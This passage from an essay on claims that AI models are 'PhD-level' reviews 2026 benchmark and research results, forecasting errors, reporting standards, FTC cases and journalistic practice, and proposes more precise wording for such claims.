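Gulf News went further, with the headline "AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won" on social media and "AI fails to match top mathematicians in landmark research-level test" on the page itself. The article (Husain, 2026) says that no model matched a top human mathematician but doesn't give the score. Castelvecchi's report in Nature gives the score and describes the method carefully, but its headline also says that humans outperformed AI.

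No human took the test. The organisers accepted only problems that some mathematician had already solved, so "humans" were certain to have solved all ten. Each contributor chose their own problem and could spend months on it, while the AI systems had 24 hours for the whole set. In a contest, mathematicians would have attempted all ten problems under the same limits. Three of the ten problems were not solved by any AI system, which is useful to know, but the results don't show how a typical mathematician would have done.

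Like many claims of "PhD-level" AI, these headlines report the result of a comparison with people that nobody had carried out. The organisers also tested only publicly available models, which excluded some of the strongest systems, such as Google's Aletheia, a specialised mathematics system, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

### Solutions to open problems

In 2026 AI systems also solved problems that no human had solved. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

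OpenAI followed this on October 6 with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% of them. Nobody had solved any of these problems before, so 6% is a much better result here than it would be on an exam.

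Solving open problems like these is much better evidence for an expert-level claim than a GPQA score, mainly because it is itself expert work. A model that has solved one has already produced a research-level result, so nobody has to infer that it could. Nobody had the answers beforehand, and specialists can check the proofs. The results also allow a comparison with people, because specialists had tried and failed to solve each problem, often for decades.

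The evidence still covers only mathematics, and only part of a mathematician's job, because people chose most of the famous problems long ago and stated them precisely. A model that solves one in 17 may still be unreliable on an ordinary request, and a proof doesn't show whether the model can design a chemistry experiment. But these results refute the claim that AI can only repeat known answers.

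### Calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics offers a way to test whether similar success extends to the rest of a science. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems contributed by specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The specialists often changed the conditions of a published calculation so that the old answer no longer applied.

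One problem adapts a calculation about black holes from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. The solver has to understand a very terse question, derive the new equations and write a program to solve them, because they can't be solved by hand. An author of the original work took about a day. The researchers estimate that before AI agents existed, the few other experts who could solve it would have needed several days.

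The researchers kept problems that AI could solve, because they wanted a representative set of hard problems. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 for an average of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21. Without web search, Astra and Opus both solved 46, although many problems depend on formulas from specialised papers. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised much of the literature.

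They had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found that the mistakes were in the human solutions and Astra's answers were right in every case. Weaker models made more obvious errors. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

Each agent took the full test only once, so small differences between their scores mean little. Some contributors had used AI while working out their own solutions, so the researchers can't rule out leaks. The researchers also had no human baseline. They relied on the contributors' knowledge of their own fields to conclude that the best agents now match world experts at calculation. That conclusion is still reasonable, given 49 of 50 correct across problems that no single physicist could cover.

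But Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late in a physicist's work. Someone must first develop a theory, ask a good question about it, and turn that question into something calculable. In their experience, agents that calculate almost perfectly are still poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When asked for new research problems, the agents focus too much on details that physicists find uninteresting. The researchers have no measurements of these weaknesses and acknowledge that others' experiences may differ. They also note that AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

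### Judgement about experiments

TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design, covers some of the judgement that a calculation test leaves out. Its main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the experts need to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. A multiplier below 1 means the model uses its experiments less efficiently than the expert.

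OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts needed only about 7% of its computing time to match its final result. OpenAI had announced in 2024 that o1 exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. The comparison isn't exact because the experts in the two tests came from different fields, but it shows that a model could score above experts on an exam and still be far worse than experts at planning research. The older models often made one workable attempt and then just adjusted its settings.

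Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it did better than the expert baseline on these tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, but its interval extended below 1. Even the strong models lacked some good research habits. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

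A second model reviewed 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions contained one either, and TasteVal's tasks may not require one, so this is weak evidence that models only recombine known ideas. The tasks also supply the problem and usually a clear score, so the results don't show whether a model could decide what was worth investigating.

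### Freelance work and the delay after GPQA

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests models on real paid freelance projects. A model's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

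Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond and 98% on the physics calculations, yet it fell short of the professional standard on nearly four in five freelance projects. This is strong evidence against calling it an expert in everything, but weaker evidence about its ability in science, because freelance projects require different skills and no doctorate. A saturated exam would also do little to identify the model that did twice as well as Astra on these projects.

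The table compares the dates of these results with September 2024, when o1 outscored OpenAI's recruited experts on GPQA Diamond.

| Result | Date | Months after o1's GPQA result |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent meets the professional standard on 2.5% of freelance projects | October 2025 | 13 |
| OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | 20 |
| Best system solves six or seven of ten First Proof problems | June 2026 | 21 |
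| Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, which beats TasteVal's expert baseline | September 2026 | 24 |
| Astra solves 49 of 50 physics calculations | October 2026 | 25 |
| Best system solves nine of ten new First Proof problems | October 2026 | 25 |
| Fable 5.2 meets the professional standard on 41.3% of freelance projects | November 2026 | 26 |

These intervals can overstate the delay, because most of the tests didn't exist in 2024 and a model may have had an ability before anyone measured it. TasteVal avoids much of this problem, since Jaffe and Sherburn ran old and new models on the same tasks. Its results suggest a delay of roughly two years between models beating experts on GPQA and beating experts at planning AI experiments. A year after the GPQA result, the best agents still failed almost all of a broad set of paid freelance work.

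A high GPQA score in 2024 was therefore a poor guide to what a model could do at the time and a better guide to what later models would do. The same delay may not hold for other kinds of work. During those two years, companies changed their training methods, gave models more tools and spent far more on computing, and the exam score caused none of these changes.

### Why percentage points are not equal steps

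The S-shaped curve in Ho and colleagues' method shows why judging progress by percentage-point gains, as people often do, can mislead. We can illustrate this with three imaginary tests, each with a slope of 3, and the capabilities of GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

| Difficulty of the test | GPT-4's predicted score | GPT-5's predicted score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | almost 100% | less than 1 |
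| 2 | 23% | 88% | 64 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 26% | 24 |

Every row compares the same models, so the difference in capability is the same in each. Someone who saw only the easy test would conclude that AI had stopped improving, while someone who saw only the middle one would conclude that it had improved dramatically.

On this curve, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by the same amount. A gain that doubles the odds raises a model's score from 2% to about 4%, from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. A rise from 2% to 4% can therefore represent as much progress as the 17-point rise from 50% to 67%. Near the top of the range, mistakes in the answer key may hide further progress.

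Sam Altman's comparison of successive GPT models to stages of education, from high school to a PhD, has a similar problem. It encourages people to expect another step up with each new version, but stages of education are not units of measurement. No stage fits the results of GPT-6 Astra, which could do physics calculations that would take a world expert a day but failed most of the freelance projects.

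Extending a straight line through percentage scores also leads to impossible forecasts. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, or six points a month. At that rate it would reach 100% in October and nearly 150% the following June. A line drawn through the first few scores on a very hard test can instead predict too little progress, because the S-shaped curve is almost flat near zero.

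A common scale avoids these limits, but forecasts based on it can still be wrong if the speed of progress changes. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that continued, the best model would reach about 4.4 in October 2028, though they call this forecast naive. A forecast made the same way in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because reasoning models arrived soon afterwards. When the researchers allowed the trend to change once, they found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

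The choice of measure can determine whether progress seems to be speeding up. In TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good the models' final results were, regardless of computing time. On that measure, performance doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no significant change of pace. Both trends come from the same experiments, so reporting only one would be accurate but misleading.

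### Benchmarks as rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that benchmarks are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how good they are. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new version of the ImageNet image recognition test, closely following the original procedure. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version, but their ranking hardly changed. Correcting the faulty problems in FrontierMath raised scores and also left the ranking much the same.

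Rankings have limits too. They mean little when the leading models are only a few questions apart, as on GPQA Diamond, and some models change places when researchers remove the answer options. Hardt himself co-wrote *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, which argues that one family of models can seem better than another just because its developers gave it more practice at the kind of task in the test. It proposes training every model on the same relevant material before comparing them.

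If Hardt is right, companies have better evidence for saying that a new model beats an old one than for saying that it is "PhD-level". The "PhD-level" claim depends on the absolute score, which can shift by many points when someone rewrites the questions or changes the procedure.

### How forecasts turned out

Over the past two years, it would usually have been a mistake to expect slower AI progress than benchmark scores suggested, despite the many reasons to doubt those scores. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had himself been more optimistic than most about its progress, compared 18 months of forecasts with the actual results. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were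 still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Corrections to the test account for part of the later rise, but the forecast was already too low before Epoch AI made them. Todd also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

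Todd gives two reasons for these errors. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also treated each percentage point as equal progress, without fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% could be as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected both mistakes.

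Expectations for research mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights.

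It was sensible to doubt that success on a test would extend to research, but this doubt concerned what existing scores showed and included no estimate of how fast models would acquire the missing abilities. A critic could be right that o1's GPQA score was weak evidence of its research skills and still be badly wrong about what its successors would do two years later.

Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median prediction of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, almost exactly the actual 40.7%, though the same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the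 pace they predicted, which they revised in July to about 75%. Todd's sample shows that people who distrusted the tests had no advantage in predicting what came next. But Todd chose the sample himself, and it covers a period when progress happened to speed up, so it doesn't establish that cautious forecasts will always be too low.

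## What accurate public claims would require of companies and journalists

A public claim about an AI model should be no broader than the evidence for it. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI could accurately have announced that GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. That claim is more impressive than "PhD-level", and readers can tell from it what the model did.

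### What companies would need to report

The table lists what a company would need to publish alongside a claim of expert-level ability. Each item guards against a mistake that has happened or nearly happened.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test, and the number and kind of questions | Treating a few questions as a whole field | GPQA Diamond has 19 biology questions |
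| The exact model, its tools and its attempts per question | Expecting results that ordinary use won't give | o1's ranking among US students on AIME relied on 1,000 answers per problem |
| The error range | Treating luck as a real difference | Four or five questions separate the top ten models on GPQA Diamond |
| Checks for contamination | Treating memory as ability | Soofi S trained on reworded GPQA questions |
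| Who the human test-takers were, and their conditions | Comparing the model with an unsuitable group | o1 beat one group of experts on GPQA Diamond and scored below another |
| Results by subject | Hiding a weak subject behind a strong one | o1 scored 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry |
| At least one result on real expert work | Treating an exam as the whole job | o1 was far less efficient than experts at planning AI experiments |

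Most of this would take a company little effort, since it already knows how many questions it used, how often the model tried each one, and which model it tested, though it may not always tell readers which model that was. Branford and Kraft cite an interview about Meta's Llama 4 models in which Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team had used different models for different benchmarks, so anyone who read the scores as the results of a single model would have been misled.

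A statement about contamination is useful only if it explains what the company did. "We filtered our training data" might describe a search for matching text, which misses most rewordings. A score on questions written after the model was trained is much better evidence that the model had not trained on them.

The last item in the table is the hardest to provide. Before calling a model "PhD-level", a company should have at least one result, judged by specialists, on work that people with PhDs in the named field actually do, such as designing experiments or proving new theorems. That result would support a claim about that field only. Large developers can afford this. Twenty-four expert attempts would cost about $219,000 at the average cost per attempt in TasteVal, the test of experiment planning.

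The company's wording also has to fit the result. OpenAI had a comparison with experts when it launched GPT-5, but Altman still called the model an expert "in anything". He could accurately have said that GPT-5 did about as well as experts, or better, on roughly half of a set of workplace tasks.

Some claims are about users, such as OpenAI's promise of "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands." No test of the model alone can support that promise, because people may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a bad answer. The right evidence is an uplift study, which measures whether people do a task better with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Kulveit and colleagues' *Position* paper recommends testing models alone for quick screening, but considers tests with real participants necessary for full validity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)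 is taking comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until February 22, 2027.

### What existing standards recommend

Much of this advice already exists in guidance for people who test models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance that NIST released in January 2026. The draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff, and it covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors, qualifying claims, and not generalising beyond what a benchmark was meant to cover.

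Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the advice on qualified claims and recommends that NIST add reliability. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Two models can both score 90% when one always fails the same tenth of the tasks and the other fails a different tenth each time. Users can learn to avoid the first model's weak spots, but they can't predict the second model's failures. People expect experts to answer consistently, so a company that claims expert-level ability should also report the share of questions its model answered correctly on every attempt.

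More recent guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they begin, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. Its example of a definition is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, which is a fair description of what GPQA Diamond measures. The guidance doesn't cover tests of whether AI can do specialised tasks at a professional level, which it treats as a separate kind of evaluation that needs experts in the field. On this view, a company with a GPQA score would need a second study to support calling its model a "PhD-level expert".

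*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), adds that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest. This would cover OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to many of the problems. The post also proposes that test-makers keep some questions unpublished, and warns that this may have to be a large share because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme initially focuses on image analysis, so it can't yet check claims based on written science questions.

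The most detailed checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025 and written in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Besides details of the human baseline, developers should report the number and type of questions, an example question with a response, the exact model version, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. They should also say which results would show that a model has a worrying ability and which would rule it out. The same practice would improve claims of expert-level performance, because a company that had to announce in advance what score would count as "PhD-level" couldn't choose the standard after seeing its model's results.

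STREAM covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, although the paper describes it as fairly easy to extend. Companies face different temptations in a product launch, because a low score on a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look safe, whereas a high score on GPQA makes it look clever. A checklist for launches would therefore need to cover extra attempts, favourable settings and the choice of tests especially closely. STREAM is also only a reporting standard, so a company could follow it fully while describing a poor test.

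YongKyung Oh's 2026 *Position* paper deals with the wording of claims that a model is "state of the art". Oh points out that a higher average doesn't mean a model is better at most things. Suppose one model scores 95%, 60% and 60% on three tests, and another scores 65% on all three. The first has the higher average, 71.7% against 65%, but scores lower on two of the three tests.

Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and checked three things:

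- whether the gap in average score was more than trivial compared with how much it varied from task to task
- whether the higher-ranked model won on more than 60% of the tasks
- whether its lead would survive the removal of up to a fifth of the tasks

In more than half of the comparisons, the higher-ranked model failed at least one of three checks. Using three checks pushes the figure up, but Oh found that it stayed above 50% when any one threshold was relaxed. On the leaderboard Oh studied most closely, failures were most common among the top ten models, the ones companies and newspapers write about. Oh's remedy requires no new experiments. Researchers would write "highest average score" when that is all they have shown, and conferences would encourage this.

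There is less evidence on whether companies follow such advice. The comparison of three model reports with STREAM can't show whether they do, because the reports came out before the standard did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure that scores leading AI developers on how much they disclose. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a fall in the index's average score from 58 to 40 over its two latest releases. The index's questions changed between editions, so disclosure may not have fallen that much. But the lower score doesn't support the hope that voluntary guidance is enough.

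### Misleading claims and the law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has acted against one company for comparing its AI with human experts. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, the service began in 2015 to fight traffic tickets and later expanded to other legal matters. The company told customers it could produce "perfectly valid legal documents" and that they could sue for assault without a lawyer.

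Its website also displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that compared the chatbot favourably with human lawyers. In a statement published by the FTC, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosted for young people.

The FTC announced its complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal work. In a letter to a member of the public, the FTC (2025) described the violation as making "unsubstantiated claims" that the service operated like a human lawyer. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and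 stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The FTC's summary of the proposed order described a wider ban on unsupported claims that the service could replace any professional service.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the argument, and the order binds only DoNotPay. The reasoning could still extend to claims of PhD-level understanding. DoNotPay compared its product with a trained professional without a test to support the comparison, and a company does the same when it calls its model an expert in every subject after testing it in three.

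The DoNotPay case also differs from OpenAI's in two ways. People pay lawyers for a service and may lose a case if they rely on a bad substitute, but a PhD is a qualification, and customers can't tell from "PhD-level" which service they can do without. DoNotPay also hadn't compared its product with lawyers, whereas OpenAI had tested o1 against people with PhDs before claiming that it exceeded their accuracy.

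Much would depend on whether a regulator regarded "PhD-level" as a factual claim. US law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, which are claims that evidence could prove or disprove. It generally tolerates puffery, which means boasts so vague or subjective that reasonable customers wouldn't rely on them, such as "the best coffee in town". Altman's remark that GPT-5 seemed to him like talking to an expert is close to opinion, and OpenAI's "helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence" is probably puffery too. "A legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" sounds more factual, because "legitimate" suggests that the claim is meant literally, and one subject in which GPT-5 fell short would disprove it. But a company could reply that the claim is too sweeping for anyone to believe.

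Because advertising law distinguishes factual claims from puffery, companies can have a reason to be vague. Regulators can check a precise claim about a named test, so a company may face less legal risk if it promises genius for everybody instead. The law is therefore useful for limiting specific false claims, but it won't by itself make companies more precise.

The FTC's more recent work on AI doesn't settle the question. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The case concerned whether the service existed as described, not how it compared with experts. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports on a proposed policy statement about another kind of deception, in which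 companies alter a model's answers to comply with state AI laws.

US states also have laws against deceptive advertising, which their attorneys general can enforce. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims about what a product can do and lets authorities demand evidence for factual claims. Like US law, it allows exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally. The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to hold up outside the test, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. That chapter concerns the assessment of serious risks, so it doesn't cover a claim of PhD-level ability made at a product launch.

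### Rewriting Google's claim about Gemini 3

Google cited two test scores for its claim that Gemini 3 Pro "demonstrates PhD-level reasoning". A statement that kept to those scores could read:

> Gemini 3 Pro answered 91.9% of the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly (95% confidence interval: 88% to 96%). Without tools, it scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test. Both tests use questions with known answers, so these scores don't show whether the model can do original research.

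This is longer than Google's sentence but still short enough for the top of an announcement. A linked report could give the details that only Google has, such as the number of attempts per question, the scores in each subject and the checks for contamination.

The rewritten statement leaves out "reasoning" because a correct multiple-choice answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Google could keep "top scores" if it named the other models and the test conditions, since xAI had already announced higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam for Grok 4. Google could also make the strong, accurate claim that Gemini 3 Pro scored 22 points higher on GPQA Diamond than the PhDs OpenAI had recruited in 2024, adding that OpenAI hadn't published the conditions under which the PhDs were tested.

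A newspaper has less room. A headline for the same news could be:

> Google's new AI gets 92% on one expert-written science test but 37.5% on a harder exam

The line below the headline could explain that neither test measures the ability to do research. The contrast between the two scores is interesting in itself, though some editors would find this headline dull next to one about superintelligence. Readers also won't think the model got nearly everything right, as they might if the headline said "top marks".

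### What journalists should ask

A reporter on a launch-day deadline can't audit a benchmark, but most of the errors in earlier coverage would have come to light with a few questions to the company:

1. *Is this a test result or an impression?* Altman's comparison of GPT-5 with a PhD-level expert was partly about how it felt to use. A reporter can quote an impression, but shouldn't turn it into a fact about the product.
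2. *How many questions did the model get wrong?* The answer shows at once whether a "record" score is also a high one.
3. *Did people take the same test, and who were they?* If nobody did, the story shouldn't say that either side won.
4. *Can readers use the model that got this score?* The best result may belong to a more expensive version, or depend on many attempts at each question.
5. *Who wrote the test, who paid for it and who ran it?* A company's own result isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know where it came from.
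6. *What do specialists in this field do that the test leaves out?* A chemist can answer this for a chemistry test better than a general commentator on AI can.

If there is time for only one question, the third is probably the most useful, because an expert-level claim is a comparison with people. The question is also useful for sceptical stories. One reporter wrote that "humans won" in the First Proof mathematics test, but asking this question would have shown that no human had taken it.

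Putting "PhD-level" in quotation marks, as the BBC did, shows that the phrase is the company's but doesn't help readers decide whether to believe the claim. A sentence describing the test would help much more, such as "The model chose among four answers to each of 198 science questions."

General rules of journalism already cover the worst problems. Under the code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists in the US, journalists should verify information before releasing it and not oversimplify when they promote or summarise a story. Britain's Editors' Code of Practice requires the press to take care to avoid inaccuracies, including "headlines not supported by the text". An editor could have used either rule to reject a headline about superintelligence on an article about a score of 37.5%.

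### Dropped caveats and short labels

One objection is that caveats rarely survive retelling. OpenAI's caveat about o1 came well below the claim it limited. Even academic critics dropped a qualifying clause when they quoted Humanity's Last Exam, so headline writers can be expected to drop qualifications too.

The best way to keep a claim accurate when people shorten it is to make the limit part of the main statement. "Gemini 3 has PhD-level reasoning, although the tests used closed questions" becomes false when someone cuts the second half. "Gemini 3 answered 92% of a set of multiple-choice science questions" avoids this problem because it describes only the test result. Someone could still shorten it to "AI aces science test", but that would exaggerate much less.

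Some existing proposals deal with this problem better than others. STREAM gives reporters and researchers something to check, but it does little for someone who sees only a headline, because it puts the information in technical reports that most people will never open. NIST's advice to qualify claims is closer to what is needed, but a qualification in a separate sentence can still be left out. Oh's proposal works better because it changes the wording of the claim itself. The order against DoNotPay goes further, since it forbids the unsupported claim regardless of caveats.

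Another objection is that the public needs short labels. Few people know what GPQA Diamond is, and they won't learn from a list of intervals and baselines that AI has changed enormously in two years. "PhD-level" does convey that models can now answer questions well beyond school level. The public has also tended to underestimate AI progress, so labels that sound too cautious could leave people even less prepared.

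This argument supports plain language but not the phrase "PhD-level", which encourages people to trust a model with anything easier than a doctorate, including tasks it may fail. A short description of a task conveys the speed of change without that side effect. "It solved a calculation that would take a leading physicist a day" and "it completed two in five freelance jobs to a professional standard" are both easy to understand. Technical checklists don't provide such sentences, so companies and reporters would have to write them, and the disclosures would let others check whether they were true.

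### When caution misleads

Claims that AI can't do something can also go beyond their evidence, as they often do in academic papers. In an audit first released in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a research database for papers on language models published from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, a language model identified 18,574 that tested such models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%).

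Those models were often not the best available. The researchers measured the difference on an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of the test. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model that Anthropic released later. The gap between the tested models and the best public ones was growing by about four points a year.

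The size of that gap is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so the researchers had to estimate most dates. For the 746 papers that did give a date and whose model had a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. Authors who report test dates may be more careful to use recent models, so the true figure could lie between the two. Both figures measure the gap at the time of testing, and newer models have usually come out by the time anyone reads a paper.

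Papers also often omit the settings they used. Of the full papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% said whether reasoning was switched on. The researchers describe an imaginary study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, with no web access and no reasoning, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor reasonably believes it. The study's data may be sound, but as with "an expert in anything", someone has turned a result from particular conditions into a statement about AI's abilities in general.

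The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, and they acknowledge that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A new model may fail in the same way as an old one, but readers can't tell from a test of the old model whether it does.

Their remedy is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that covers details such as the exact model, the test date, the reasoning setting and the available tools. They want journals to enforce it and research funders to make it a condition of grants, which would give it more force than voluntary guidance. They also want funders to pay for access to current models, since cost may be one reason researchers test older ones.

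Even complete disclosure could mislead a general reader. Someone who learns that GPT-4o mini failed a diagnosis test in 2026 may not know that much stronger models were available. Researchers and reporters should say how the tested model compared with the best ones at the time, just as companies should say how their human test-takers compared with specialists. For the imaginary study, "Older, low-cost chatbot fails diagnosis test" would fit in a headline and would stay accurate after the next model came out.
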